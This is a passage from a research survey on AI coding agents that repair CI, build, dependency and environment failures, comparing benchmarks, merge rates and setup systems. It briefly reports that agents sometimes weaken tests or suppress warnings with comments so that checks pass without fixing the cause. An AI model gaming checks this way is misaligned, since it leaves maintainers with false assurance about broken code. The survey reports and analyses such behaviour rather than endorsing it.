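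EvidenT compares 100 of the failed RISC-V builds with the nearest successful build of the same package. The changes were mainly in the build recipe in 72 cases and mainly in source archives or other packaging files in the other 28. The abstract describes the 72 percent as failures that stem from dependency and environment misconfigurations, but the figure is based on where maintainers made changes. Sorted by cause, the same 100 failures comprised 44 test failures, 27 compilation failures, 21 dependency failures and 8 packaging failures.

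Where a failure was repaired is therefore a poor guide to its cause. Maintainers can deal with many kinds of failure in the recipe, by turning off a flag, adding a missing package or applying a patch to the source. They may also have edited the recipe for unrelated reasons, such as moving to a new release. In 27 of the 72 cases, more than 50 lines of the recipe had changed.

### Restoring old builds

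A build can also break when neither the code nor the processor has changed. Security researchers need to rebuild old versions of programs to reproduce known vulnerabilities. In *RELAY*, Nourry and Higo (2026) tried this with 14,159 cases from OSS-Fuzz, the service whose broken builds FuzzMedic repaired. Although each case specifies the exact version of the source code, 69.7 percent no longer got through the rebuild and the checks that follow it. Among the causes were that maintainers had retired the container images that builds start from, removed old packages and moved downloads.

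Since the code worked when OSS-Fuzz first found the crash, the RELAY system is not allowed to change it. The system can edit only the files that set up the build, such as Dockerfiles, scripts and package settings. It divides the work between reusable rules and an agent:

1. It groups failures by type, stage and error text, after removing details such as paths and version numbers.
2. If a group has no rule yet, a language model reads logs from a few of its cases and writes one. The rule states when it applies and what to change.
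3. RELAY rebuilds those cases, and keeps the rule if a build succeeds or fails in a different way.
4. It applies the rule to every other case that matches, without calling a model.
5. When no rule applies any longer, an agent works on the remaining case alone, for up to five builds.

One rule handles a missing version of the Rust compiler by reading the version from the path that failed and installing it, which recovered 22 cases across seven projects. The failures in RELAY's runs were repetitive enough to make such rules worthwhile. The ten largest groups of failures accounted for 31 percent of the 4,513 cases with detailed logs.

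RELAY attempted 2,451 cases and restored 469 with the help of rules. Only 52 of the 408 rules it applied contributed to these successes. Nourry and Higo then compared the rules with two agents on 50 cases that were still broken. One agent ran the open model Qwen3.8-27B and the other ran GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Method | Restored, of 50 | Builds per restored case |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 30 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26 | 5.6 |
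| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 | 3.7 |
| Rules, then Qwen3.8-27B | 39 | 2.8 |
| Rules, then GPT-5.6 Terra | 37 | 2.2 |

The comparison favors the rules because they had already restored all 50 cases. The last two rows are estimates that Nourry and Higo made by adding an agent's separate results to those of the rules. On 57 cases that the rules had failed to restore, Qwen3.8-27B restored 16 and GPT-5.6 Terra restored 10. On 400 cases that RELAY hadn't tried, the rules restored none, and in 376 of them no rule matched the error. The earlier work had already covered many of the common failures, so the 400 were probably harder than average.

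### One repair exposes the next failure

In old builds, as in CI runs, earlier faults hide later ones. Replacing a missing container image may reveal a missing package, and installing that package may reveal a compiler error. RELAY therefore counts an edit that replaces one failure with another as progress, keeps it, and continues from the new failure. It counts a success only when the build works. An agent that returns to a saved state after every failed command would discard such an edit.

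One rule was enough for 396 of the 469 restored builds, and the other 73 typically needed two. But RELAY had a limited set of rules and stopped when none applied, so builds that needed many repairs are probably among its failures.

A new error doesn't always mean a build is closer to working. The rules for three strategies, which dealt with retired Go and Rust images and the version of Go in Kubernetes projects, led to a different failure 575 times and never to a working build.

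Some builds that work after a repair would have worked without it. When RELAY reran cases without any repair, 286 of the 2,451 succeeded. Nourry and Higo ran 49 repaired cases with and without the repair. The build worked only with the repair in 24 of them, and it worked either way in the other 25. If that sample is typical, the rules were necessary for about 230 of the 469 restored builds.

PhantomRun and Build-bench reproduced each failure before trying to repair it, but neither reports rerunning the unrepaired build afterwards. Their success rates may therefore include some builds that would have succeeded without a repair. This could account for part of PhantomRun's 65 percent success rate on environment failures.

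## Repairs by coding agents in working projects

Maintainers of working projects usually accept a repair by merging its pull request and reject it by closing the request. GitHub keeps a public record of these decisions. The record covers far more changes than any benchmark, but a merged repair isn't always correct.

### Merge rates by task

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests to projects with more than 100 stars, made by five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Maintainers merged 71.5 percent of the pull requests. All of them date from before December 2025, so the models behind them were at least a year old by December 2026.

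Each pull request has a label for the kind of task. The table leaves out a few reverts and unclassified changes.

| Task | Pull requests | Merged, all agents | Codex | Copilot | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 3,887 | 84% | 92% | 61% | 71% |
| CI | 411 | 79% | 86% | 63% | 61% |
| Tests | 2,356 | 79% | 84% | 37% | 50% |
| Style | 188 | 78% | 85% | 40% | 68% |
| Build | 627 | 74% | 87% | 50% | 58% |
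| New features | 14,450 | 71% | 81% | 38% | 54% |
| Restructuring | 2,288 | 70% | 80% | 48% | 57% |
| Routine upkeep | 896 | 69% | 84% | 44% | 57% |
| Bug fixes | 8,106 | 65% | 82% | 42% | 43% |
| Performance | 340 | 55% | 68% | 27% | 35% |

Ehsani and colleagues conclude that documentation, CI and build changes do best, but they give overall rates only for those three, bug fixes and performance changes. Overall rates calculated from their figures for each agent are slightly higher for test and style changes than for build changes. Documentation, CI and build changes still do better than bug fixes and performance changes.

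Merge rates depend more on the agent than on the task. Codex opened 65 percent of the pull requests, and even its lowest merge rate, for performance, is higher than Copilot's rate for any task in the table. Codex also wrote a larger share of the build changes (63 percent) than of the bug fixes (54 percent). If the bug fixes had come from the same mix of agents as the build changes, maintainers would have merged about 69 percent of them instead of 65, closing about two-fifths of the gap between the two tasks.

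### Failing checks

Ehsani and colleagues also counted how many of a project's automatic checks failed on the last commit of each pull request. Most merged pull requests had few or no failures, while many unmerged ones had several.

The paper reports the difference in failing checks as a Cliff's delta of 0.24 and gives no average counts. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one is 24 percentage points more likely to have more failing checks than to have fewer.

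Each additional failing check is associated with about 15 percent lower odds of merging. A pull request with a 71.5 percent chance of merging would have about a 68 percent chance with one more failing check and about 61 percent with three more. Maintainers therefore merge some changes that fail a check, perhaps because the check was already failing or they consider it unimportant. CI-Repair-Bench would count these changes as unrepaired. Another weakness of counting failing checks is that a project with no automatic checks always has zero failures.

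### Why maintainers turned changes down

The team read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still available. No person had responded meaningfully to 228 of them. Another 142 duplicated work in a different pull request, and 99 failed the build or tests because of their own changes. Only 34 were closed mainly because the code was wrong or incomplete. Failed builds and tests account for 18 percent of the available pull requests, or 30 percent excluding the ignored ones. The sample covers the five agents about equally, so it doesn't represent the full set, where Codex dominates.

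Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, looked more closely at the 8,106 bug fixes in the same data. Maintainers had merged 65.0 percent, closed 26.1 percent without merging and left 8.9 percent open. The team read 326 of the closed ones:

| Main reason for closing | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Another pull request had solved the problem | 72 | 22.1% |
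| Tests failed | 59 | 18.1% |
| Fix was wrong or incomplete | 50 | 15.3% |
| No activity for a long time | 30 | 9.2% |
| Problem was minor or out of date | 26 | 8.0% |
| Deployment failed | 10 | 3.1% |
| Build failed | 7 | 2.1% |
| Other reasons, including unfinished or missing reviews | 72 | 22.1% |

Codex accounts for 50 of the 59 test failures, so that share could be quite different with another mix of agents. The breakdown by agent has errors, though, because the reasons listed for Codex add up to 108 and the sample has only 91 Codex pull requests.

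Build failures are rare in this sample, more likely because these are bug fixes in projects whose builds mostly worked already than because agents cope well with builds. A change to one function seldom affects the packages or the machine. The sample resembles SWE-bench in that respect.

In one example from Alam and colleagues, an agent tried to fix a version conflict in Azure Cloud Shell, Microsoft's command line in the browser. Several of the included modules had mismatched versions, which caused errors when a user loaded them. The agent proposed matching versions and added several commits in response to reviewers, but the pull request kept failing its tests and a maintainer closed it.

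Neither study gives a separate merge rate for dependency updates, which may be counted as build changes along with changes to build scripts.

### Why the merge rates look better than the test results

Maintainers merged 79 percent of the agents' CI changes and 74 percent of their build changes. At face value, these rates contradict the results of CI-Repair-Bench, where GPT-5-mini repaired almost no configuration or environment failures.

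Most of the conflict comes from comparing different kinds of work. Every case in CI-Repair-Bench starts with a failed run. A pull request gets the label "CI" or "build" for what it changes, whether or not anything was broken. A pull request that adds a job to run existing tests on another version of Python could get the "CI" label. Ehsani and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,038 CI and build changes repaired a failure.

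Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, studied 9,428 closed pull requests by the same five agents in 489 Python projects. They found that people mostly chose repetitive, well-structured tasks for the agents. Pull requests for narrow, clearly defined tasks generally had higher merge rates than those for tasks that required wide knowledge of the project.

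CI and build changes make up only 3 percent of Ehsani and colleagues' data, and developers may be giving agents only the ones they expect to go well. The data also excludes any bad attempts that users discarded before opening a pull request. Neither Ehsani's team nor Alam's separates changes that a maintainer asked an agent to make from changes that an outsider submitted.

The size of the changes is a weaker explanation. Unmerged pull requests tend to be larger, but the difference is small (a Cliff's delta of 0.17 for lines and 0.10 for files), and the paper doesn't give sizes by task. Ehsani and colleagues write that each extra line lowers the odds of merging by about 1 percent, but their coefficient implies a drop of about 3 percent for every 10,000 lines. Still, the sizes vary so widely that a model that assumes a constant effect per line may miss a real effect, and one maintainer in the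 sample asked for smaller pull requests.

The published figures are not enough for a good estimate of how much of the contradiction is due to selection, but they show that merge rates depend heavily on which pull requests a study counts. Copilot's rate is 43 percent in Ehsani and colleagues' data and 69 percent in Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' Python sample. The first study counts pull requests that are still open, which lowers its rate, and the second leaves them out. The two studies also cover different projects.

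### Merged changes and correct changes

A merge doesn't prove that a repair is correct, since the person who accepted it may have looked at it only briefly. Passing checks don't prove it either, because agents sometimes weaken tests, as in some of the DepBench upgrades, or suppress a warning instead of fixing its cause.

The best evidence on the quality of merged changes comes from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, who compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the people's, or less often, and most differences were not statistically significant.

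That is reassuring about the ordinary changes that agents make, but it doesn't show whether agents can repair a broken environment, because people mostly gave them other work. The comparison also includes only changes that passed review, and it doesn't count bugs in either group that nobody has found yet.

Not every closed pull request is a failed repair. In Alam and colleagues' sample, 126 of the 326 closures (39 percent) were due to failed tests, builds or deployments, or to wrong or incomplete fixes. Some of the 72 fixes superseded by another pull request may have worked.

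### An upgrade that passed the checks at Spotify

According to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025), an automated system had produced around half of the company's pull requests since mid-2024. It worked well for simple, repeatable changes, and the company later added AI agents for more complex ones.

In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (September 2026), Singer, Spotify's head of technology and platforms, writes that an automated dependency upgrade earlier that year passed the company's checks, then failed in production and affected users. Singer doesn't name the package or explain the fault. The incident is weak evidence about language models in particular, because Singer also doesn't say whether an AI agent or an ordinary script made the upgrade.

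Spotify merges the vast majority of its automated changes without human review once they pass the safety checks. In response to the failure, it is strengthening its safeguards, improving its ability to roll back changes, and scheduling automated changes for when the team that owns the software is working. The last two measures make a bad upgrade easier to notice and undo, but they don't prevent one.

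Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). At the same failure rate, twice as many changes would cause twice as many failures. Singer blames the pace of change rather than the quality of AI-written code, though the post gives no failure rates for AI-written or human-written code. The post also credits agents with a Java migration across the company's backend services in three days. Agents in FreshBrew migrated only about half of their projects, but Singer doesn't report how many of Spotify's services needed human help.

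An incident at Buffer, a service for scheduling social media posts, shows how upgrading a package for one service can break another. Several of Buffer's services share a repository and a lockfile. A person or tool upgraded a package for one service, which rewrote the lockfile and changed package versions for unrelated code, including the website's frontend. The frontend then failed at runtime. The first attempt to undo the change had no effect because it didn't trigger a new build. Buffer recovered about 25 minutes after declaring the incident.

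Testing only the upgraded service could have missed this fault, because it came from the lockfile and appeared in another program that nobody had meant to change.

### Products for repair and diagnosis

Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub now sell agents that repair security faults. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes the version for faults in a project's own code, released in July. A scanner reports a fault, a user assigns it to the agent, and the agent explores the relevant files and proposes a fix. The agent then reruns the scan and opens a pull request if the alert is gone.

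In October, *Introducing Agentic Autofix for code and dependencies* (Jiang, 2026) announced a limited preview of Agentic Autofix for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting and building code. This version also handles packages with known security faults. A user selects an alert, and the agent can open a pull request with a proposed change and an explanation. Teams can give it written instructions, such as their procedure for updating a package and the compatibility checks to make. People still decide what to merge. Jiang reports no acceptance or error rate.

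In an interview with Zorz (2026), *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI*, GitHub's vice president of product management, Marcelo Oliveira, said that customers using the previous version of the tool, which only suggested fixes, fixed their backlog of security alerts at four times the rate of teams without it. The figure measures how quickly alerts disappear, not the share of fixes that customers accepted or later had to undo. Customers who turn the tool on may also be more determined to clear their backlog in the first place.

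According to Oliveira, the new agent reruns both the scanner and the project's tests. For dependencies, the tests matter more, because a scanner can confirm that the faulty version of a package is gone but not that the program works with the new one. The tests may still miss a problem, since Spotify's upgrade had also passed its checks.

Red Hat, which sells Linux and related software to companies, has built the Pipeline Failure Analyzer, a tool that concentrates on diagnosis. In *How we cut CI failure triage from hours to minutes using AI*, Lustosa (2026) explains that after a nightly build for several kinds of processor, the team could face 80 failed jobs, each with a log of up to 50,000 lines. A single missing dependency could cause many of the failures, so an engineer had to read enough of the logs to tell which failures shared a cause. Lustosa reports that the tool cut this work from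 hours to minutes, but that doesn't show how often it finds the right cause.

Red Hat describes a separate workflow for OpenShift, its platform for running containers, in which an agent researches a security problem and suggests a fix. A person reviews the suggestion and applies it with one click, and the pipeline then runs again to check the result.

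## What explains the gap

In the same CI runs, GPT-5-mini repaired 17.8 percent of linting failures and about 3 percent of environment failures. The model, the prompts, the limit of one patch and the final check were the same for both. Five explanations fit at least some of the evidence. The error message may not show the cause. The model may lack facts that the project doesn't contain. Commands that change a machine have lasting effects, and the feedback on them comes late. Models may have had too little practice at tasks other than editing code. The measurements may exaggerate the difference.

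### The message does not show the cause

If agents struggle mainly because they don't know where the fault is, most of their failures should be misdiagnoses, and telling them the location should close much of the gap.

Models repair more failures when they are told where the problem is. In Wynter's experiment, findings from a commercial checker nearly doubled Fable 5.1's repair rate, and BBCFixer helped mostly when it found the package function whose behavior had changed. In both cases, the ordinary error output did not help locate the problem.

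Other failures are more common than misdiagnosis, though. In the best pairing that Luo and colleagues tested on dependency upgrades, GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI, the labelling models found a wrong diagnosis in 25 of the 103 failed runs, an incomplete migration in 43, and wrong behavior after the upgrade in 44. The count of wrong diagnoses may be low, because the label required evidence that the agent had based its repair on the mistake. But the agent stated a specific theory of what the upgrade had broken in 181 of its 203 runs and solved only 100 tasks, so having a theory was evidently not enough.

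During setup, the fault is often in an earlier step than the one that fails. Li and colleagues counted how often HerAgent tried to patch the failing block. On Repo2Run, it averaged 7.2 such repairs on failed projects and 2.1 on successful ones, which they take as a sign that the cause lay outside that block. On the other three benchmarks, the difference was less than one repair.

An error message that implies an edit also helps more than a location does. On packages moved to Arm processors, GPT-5 repaired compiler flag errors more often than type and header errors. Compiler flag errors name the flag but come from build settings, while type and header errors usually come with a file and a line. So the explanation works best for systems that submit one patch and can't investigate, and is weaker for agents that can run commands.

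### Facts that are not in the project

A repair can depend on which package versions a registry offers, or on a change to a package after the model's training data ended. If models fail because they lack this information, giving it to the same model should help, while a stronger model without it should do little better.

Correct version data alone got more of GPT-4o's DI-BENCH projects working, especially in Rust. In *SetupX*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a broader source of information, a store of repairs that had worked on other projects.

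Each entry in the store holds the error text and conditions it applies to, advice, the commands to carry it out, and a record of how often the entry has helped. One entry concerns Poetry, a Python package manager that uses a lockfile. When Poetry reports a version conflict, an agent may fall back on pip, lose the locked versions and cause further conflicts. The entry's advice is to resolve the conflict inside Poetry. The store had recommended this entry 63 times, with 37 successes and 15 failures.

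When a command fails, the system ranks the entries by a score:

score = similarity × (1 + success rate) × boost

Similarity measures how closely the entry matches the current situation, and the success rate is successes divided by recommendations. Entries with at least five recommendations get a boost of 1.5 if their success rate is at least 0.2 and 0.6 if it is below 0.1. All other entries get a boost of 1. The Poetry entry's record multiplies its similarity by about 2.4, so an untried entry needs more than twice the similarity to outrank it. A model then reads the ten best entries and picks three. At the next search, a model checks up to five of the agent's later steps to judge whether the advice worked, and updates the record.

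Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 Python projects from EnvBench, after removing all of the store's entries that came from those projects. The agent set up 82 projects without the store and 92 with it, using qwen3.5-plus both times. That difference is only slightly larger than chance might produce between two single runs.

Access to the store was not enough by itself. When the system supplied the three closest matches without a model choosing among them, the score was 86. When the team also added irrelevant entries, the score fell to 81, no better than with no store.

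Replacing qwen3.5-plus with Claude Opus 4.6 left the score at 92 and cost over ten times as much. Zhou and colleagues conclude that retrieval and system design matter more than the model. But Opus could have gained at most eight projects, and both models ran with the store switched on, so the comparison can't show whether Opus would have needed it.

The store also did little for the 19 hardest projects, raising their success rate by 7 percentage points, or one or two projects. Most of the ten extra successes were therefore easier cases, as one would expect if the store mainly supplies fixes for common problems, such as a missing build tool.

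Some of the information the model lacks is in the project itself. *PIPer* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2025) examines the setup scripts that GPT-4o wrote for 40 projects. In a quarter of the projects, the script left out packages that the code used but the project's configuration files didn't list. In 22.5 percent, it left out optional packages needed for development, such as test tools. Version conflicts caused failures in only 7.5 percent. A search through the import lines would have found many of the unlisted packages, but GPT-4o had to write each script in one go, without searching.

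None of these experiments compares failures from before and after a model's training cutoff. The idea that models fail because packages have changed since training is plausible but untested.

### Actions that leave traces, and feedback that comes late

A failed installation can leave packages behind, and the wrong language version may cause errors only several steps later, whereas running a linter doesn't change the code. If these problems are the main cause of the gap, returning to a clean state and checking earlier should each prevent many failures.

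When an agent sets up a project, recording the fixes that work seems to matter more than returning to a clean state after a failure. Taking a snapshot before each command made only a small difference to Repo2Run's agent. Among the versions of HerAgent that ran single commands, the one that undid failed commands set up far fewer projects than the one that left the machine as it was but added each successful fix to the setup script.

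Mistakes discovered late take much longer to fix, however. In HerAgent, running the next planned block took 0.5 to 1.7 minutes on average. Returning to an earlier block and replaying everything after it took about 10, 17 and 38 minutes on three of the benchmarks, so an agent with an hour can recover from very few such mistakes.

The stronger evidence concerns feedback. Li and colleagues collected figures from earlier studies that compared a full setup system with a single attempt at writing the whole setup. In ExecutionAgent's study, the single attempt reached 10.0 percent and the full system 66.0 percent. In Repo2Run's, the figures were 22.1 and 86.0 percent. The full systems differ from a single attempt in several ways, so the whole difference can't be attributed to feedback.

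*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project at Alibaba, better isolates the effect of feedback. An agent turned merged pull requests into test environments by building each project and writing a script that should fail on the original code and pass on the developers' fix. The agent could run the script on both versions and rewrite it if it gave the wrong result. On pull requests set aside for testing, this loop raised the success rate from 82.6 to 94 percent, which removed about two-thirds of the failures.

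Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MEnvAgent*, avoided much of the long sequence of steps. Their system keeps every environment that has worked. For a new task from the same project, it starts from the saved environment closest in version and adds whatever is missing. With the model Kimi-K2 and ten Python tasks per project, the share of tasks whose tests passed was:

| Starting point | Tests passed | Average time |
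|---|---|---|
| Bare system | 40.5% | 71 minutes |
| Saved environment, unchanged | 52.0% | 46 minutes |
| Saved environment, adapted by the agent | 59.0% | 39 minutes |

A saved environment contains both the right package versions and a machine in a good state, so the gain from reusing one supports the explanation about missing facts as much as the one about lasting effects. The gain also depends on having worked on the same project before. With only one task per project, the system had almost nothing to reuse and did no better than when it started from a bare system.

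### Too little practice at anything but code edits

Much of the public training material for coding agents follows the pattern of SWE-bench, where the agent edits code in an environment that somebody has already built. If a lack of training on setup explains the gap, a model trained on setup should get better at it even when the software around the model stays the same.

Kovrigin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on consumer hardware. It receives information about a project and writes one setup script, but cannot run anything. In the first stage of training, it imitated 2,500 scripts that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had written and that ran without errors.

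The second stage used reinforcement learning. Running every script in its own container would have used a lot of computing resources, so GPT-4.1 read each script and predicted the outcome instead. The reward was −1 if the answer contained no script and 0 if GPT-4.1 predicted that the script would fail. Otherwise, it was 1 minus a hundredth of the predicted number of import problems, with a minimum of 0. A script predicted to leave 30 import problems earned 0.7.

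The table gives the average number of projects set up per run on EnvBench. For the other two benchmarks, it gives the number of tasks solved at least once in five or ten attempts.

| Model | EnvBench (of 329) | Repo2Run, five attempts (of 420) | Terminal-Bench, ten attempts (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 2.6 | 32 | 8 |
| Imitation only | 13.0 | 98 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 11.8 | 77 | 9 |
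| Both stages (PIPer) | 19 | 103 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 67 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 106 | 45 |

After training, a very small model performed about as well as GPT-4o on EnvBench and came close to GPT-5 on Repo2Run. The training used 228 of the EnvBench projects but none from Repo2Run, so memorizing particular projects doesn't explain the gain.

But 19 of 329 is still under 6 percent. Much of the improvement was in writing scripts that run at all, as the number that ended with an error fell from 294 to 183. The practice also didn't carry over to Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work over many steps. The result there fell slightly, from 8 to 4.

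In *DockSmith*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test, because their model could act on feedback and the surrounding system didn't change. They started with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model already trained for coding. They recorded successful runs of an existing system in which four cooperating agents built containers for GitHub projects. They discarded long and repetitive runs, took more of the difficult builds than the easy ones, and trained the model on the rest. No project in the training data appears in the tests.

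The test was Multi-Docker-Eval, which covers nine languages and requires the project's tests to go from failing to passing in the container. In the same four-agent system, the trained model solved 39.7 percent of the tasks and the untrained one 19.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35.5 percent and GPT-5-mini 34.1 percent.

JavaScript rose from 12 to 52 percent and Python from 24 to 51 percent, but Rust only rose from 25 to 30 percent, and C stayed at 20 percent. Practice helped most in languages with one standard way to install packages and run tests.

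Other groups now generate environments in bulk. Chen and colleagues produced 807,693 from 52,960 projects. To do so cheaply, they trained a model on successful builds. It solved 251 of 320 test cases, compared with 249 for Claude Opus 4.5. They don't report the model's score before this training, so the gain from it is unknown. Guo and colleagues built 3,005 tasks from 942 projects in ten languages.

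Both groups then trained models on successful runs of agents fixing bugs inside the finished containers. In SWE-Universe, this raised a Qwen model's score from 50.3 to over 61 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. In MEnvAgent, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rose from 7.5 to 54.6 percent on the same test, and Qwen3-Coder-30B, which had already had a lot of agent training, rose from 45.2 to 53.4 percent.

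None of those gains is in setup. The environments gave the models more practice at editing code where everything already works, which adds to the imbalance that, under this explanation, causes the gap. The useful data for setup are the records of how agents built the environments, which DockSmith learned from.

### Measurement

The widest gaps in the published scores come from setting different experiments side by side:

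| Task | Score | What counts as success | Model | Harness | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single code-quality warnings in Java | 96.8% of 1,000 warnings | Project builds, warning is gone, no new warnings, tests pass | GPT-4.1 mini | CodeCureAgent | One run of up to 40 cycles |
| Linting failures in full CI runs | 17.8% of 208 labels | Every job in the workflow passes | GPT-5-mini | Muna and colleagues' repair system | One patch |
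| Environment failures in full CI runs | 3.1% of 32 labels | Every job in the workflow passes | GPT-5-mini | Muna and colleagues' repair system | One patch |
| Setup from a bare system, average run | 72.8% of 54 projects | One command chosen for the project reports success | GPT-5.4 | HerAgent | One run of up to 20 repairs |
| Setup from a bare system, best of three | 90.7% of 54 projects | One command chosen for the project reports success | GPT-5.4 | HerAgent | Three runs |

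Only the two rows for CI runs can be compared directly, since they share a check, a model, a harness and a number of attempts. Careless comparison across the table would make linting look both almost solved and mostly unsolved, and environment work look easier than linting. The first and second rows differ in all four of those respects, and also in language and in what they count. CodeCureAgent handled one warning at a time in projects that already built, and its score includes 303 warnings that it suppressed with a comment. A CI run can contain many warnings as well as a broken test.

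The environment failures and the setup projects also involve different tasks. In the CI runs, the model had to repair a broken workflow with a single patch, without running anything, and every job had to pass. HerAgent used a newer model, built each environment from scratch, and could try again after an error, and only one command had to succeed.

Requiring every check to pass lowers a score quickly as the number of faults grows. Suppose a run has five faults and a system has a 90 percent chance of repairing each one. If the repairs are independent, it has about a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of repairing all five. With ten faults, the chance falls to about 35 percent, even though the system is just as good at repairing each fault.

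Real repairs aren't independent. A mistake about how a project works will probably cause a model to get several of its faults wrong, so failures cluster in the same runs and more of the other runs succeed completely. In the extreme case, the chance of repairing all five is 90 percent. Repairs can also interfere with each other, as when a change of package version fixes an import and breaks a test. This can lower the chance to 50 percent. The 90 percent figure doesn't hold if one fault hides another, because a system allowed only one patch may never reach the hidden fault.

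Having to clear every warning in a run can't account for the whole drop from 96.8 to 17.8 percent. If each warning independently had a 96.8 percent chance of being cleared, a run would need about 53 warnings for the chance of clearing them all to fall to 17.8 percent. Some linter runs do report dozens of warnings, but that is unlikely to be typical. The single patch and the weaker search for the fault must explain a good deal of the rest.

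The choice of check can also make setup look more successful than it is. EnvBench's agent set up 90 of Zhou and colleagues' 100 projects according to EnvBench's own criterion, a static check of the code's imports. Zhou and colleagues then applied a stricter procedure, in which one agent inspects the finished environment and lists possible faults, with evidence for each, and a second agent runs commands to confirm or reject them. Only 38 projects passed. The team designed this procedure along with SetupX and used the same model as the agent and the judge, so SetupX may have had an advantage.

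A looser check can even change which model comes first. Some test scripts in SWE-Universe searched the source for the text of the fix instead of running any code. With those scripts included, Claude Sonnet 4 leads with 85.6 percent, against 82.5 percent for the SWE-Universe team's own model. Without them, the team's model leads with 78.4 percent, against 75.6 percent for Sonnet.

Differences in measurement explain most of the contradictions between studies, but a gap remains within CI-Repair-Bench, which applied the same check to both kinds of failure. However, its rules against new files and retries probably hurt environment repairs more than code repairs.

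### The model or the harness

Several studies held either the model or the harness fixed and changed the other:

| Held fixed | Varied | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on dependency upgrades | Four harnesses | 34.5% | 49.3% |
| Copilot CLI on dependency upgrades | Three models | 28.1% | 49.3% |
| qwen3.5-plus on 100 Python setups | Eight systems | 38% | 92% |
| SetupX with its store | Two models | 92% | 92% |
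| GPT-5.4 on SetupBench, best of three | Seven versions of HerAgent | 25.9% | 90.7% |
| HerAgent on SetupBench, average run | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 | 58.6% | 72.8% |
| SWE-Universe's building agent | Nine models | 48.8% | 78.4% |

The harness matters at least as much as the model in setup, but somewhat less in upgrades. The ranges depend on what each team chose to include. Li and colleagues deliberately weakened some versions of HerAgent, and testing weaker models would have widened the ranges for models.

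GPT-5.5 solved 126 of the 203 upgrade tasks in at least one of its four harnesses, and 100 in its best one. So at least 26 of the tasks it failed in Copilot CLI were within its ability. Some of those 26 successes came from luck, since four harnesses also meant four attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash together solved only 12 tasks that GPT-5.5 never did.

No pairing solved the remaining 65 tasks. These failures are the most likely to reflect a limit of the models themselves, but some of the tasks may have hidden tests that accept only the developers' own repair, as in the GitLab example.

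### Weak reasoning, or missing tools and practice

Muna and colleagues argue that dependency and environment failures require reasoning about how a project's structure, tools and components fit together, and that stronger models have not yet helped much. The upgrade results offer some support. Agents fail more often when more places have to agree, even when they can run everything and have an hour. The hidden tests changed an average of 76 lines in 4.1 files for tasks that GPT-5.5 never solved, compared with 37 lines in 2.2 files for tasks that it solved in all four harnesses. GPT-5.5 failed in every harness on 29 of the 55 tasks whose tests combined several kinds of change in behavior, compared with 8 of the 47 whose tests changed only test data or setup.

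On this view, tools and stores of past repairs hide the weakness. A stored entry about Poetry is the result of someone else's reasoning, so it doesn't help with a problem nobody has seen before. RELAY's repair rules had restored hundreds of old builds but restored none of the next 400 cases.

Zhou and colleagues and the DockSmith team come close to the other view, that models can already do much of this work when given a reasonable chance. A model that sets up 38 projects in one system and 92 in another can't lack the reasoning that most of them need. Training on roughly the right kind of task doubled a 30-billion-parameter model's score, and it then beat larger models that hadn't had that training. People are also a poor standard here, since eight professional developers failed on every sampled project that Repo2Run's agent had failed on.

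The two views are hard to separate because DockSmith's gain from training could come from better reasoning about dependencies or from familiarity with common build errors. Its results by language suggest familiarity, since it didn't improve at all on C, where projects vary most in how they build. Supporters of the first view would reply that C is where reasoning is needed, while supporters of the second would attribute the result to too little variety in the C training data.

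A fairer test would use one model and one harness on CI runs that each have a single fault, half of them in linting and half in the environment. The agent would be free to edit any file and rerun the workflow. Muna and colleagues fixed the model and the harness, but their runs often had several faults, and the model had only one attempt at a patch.
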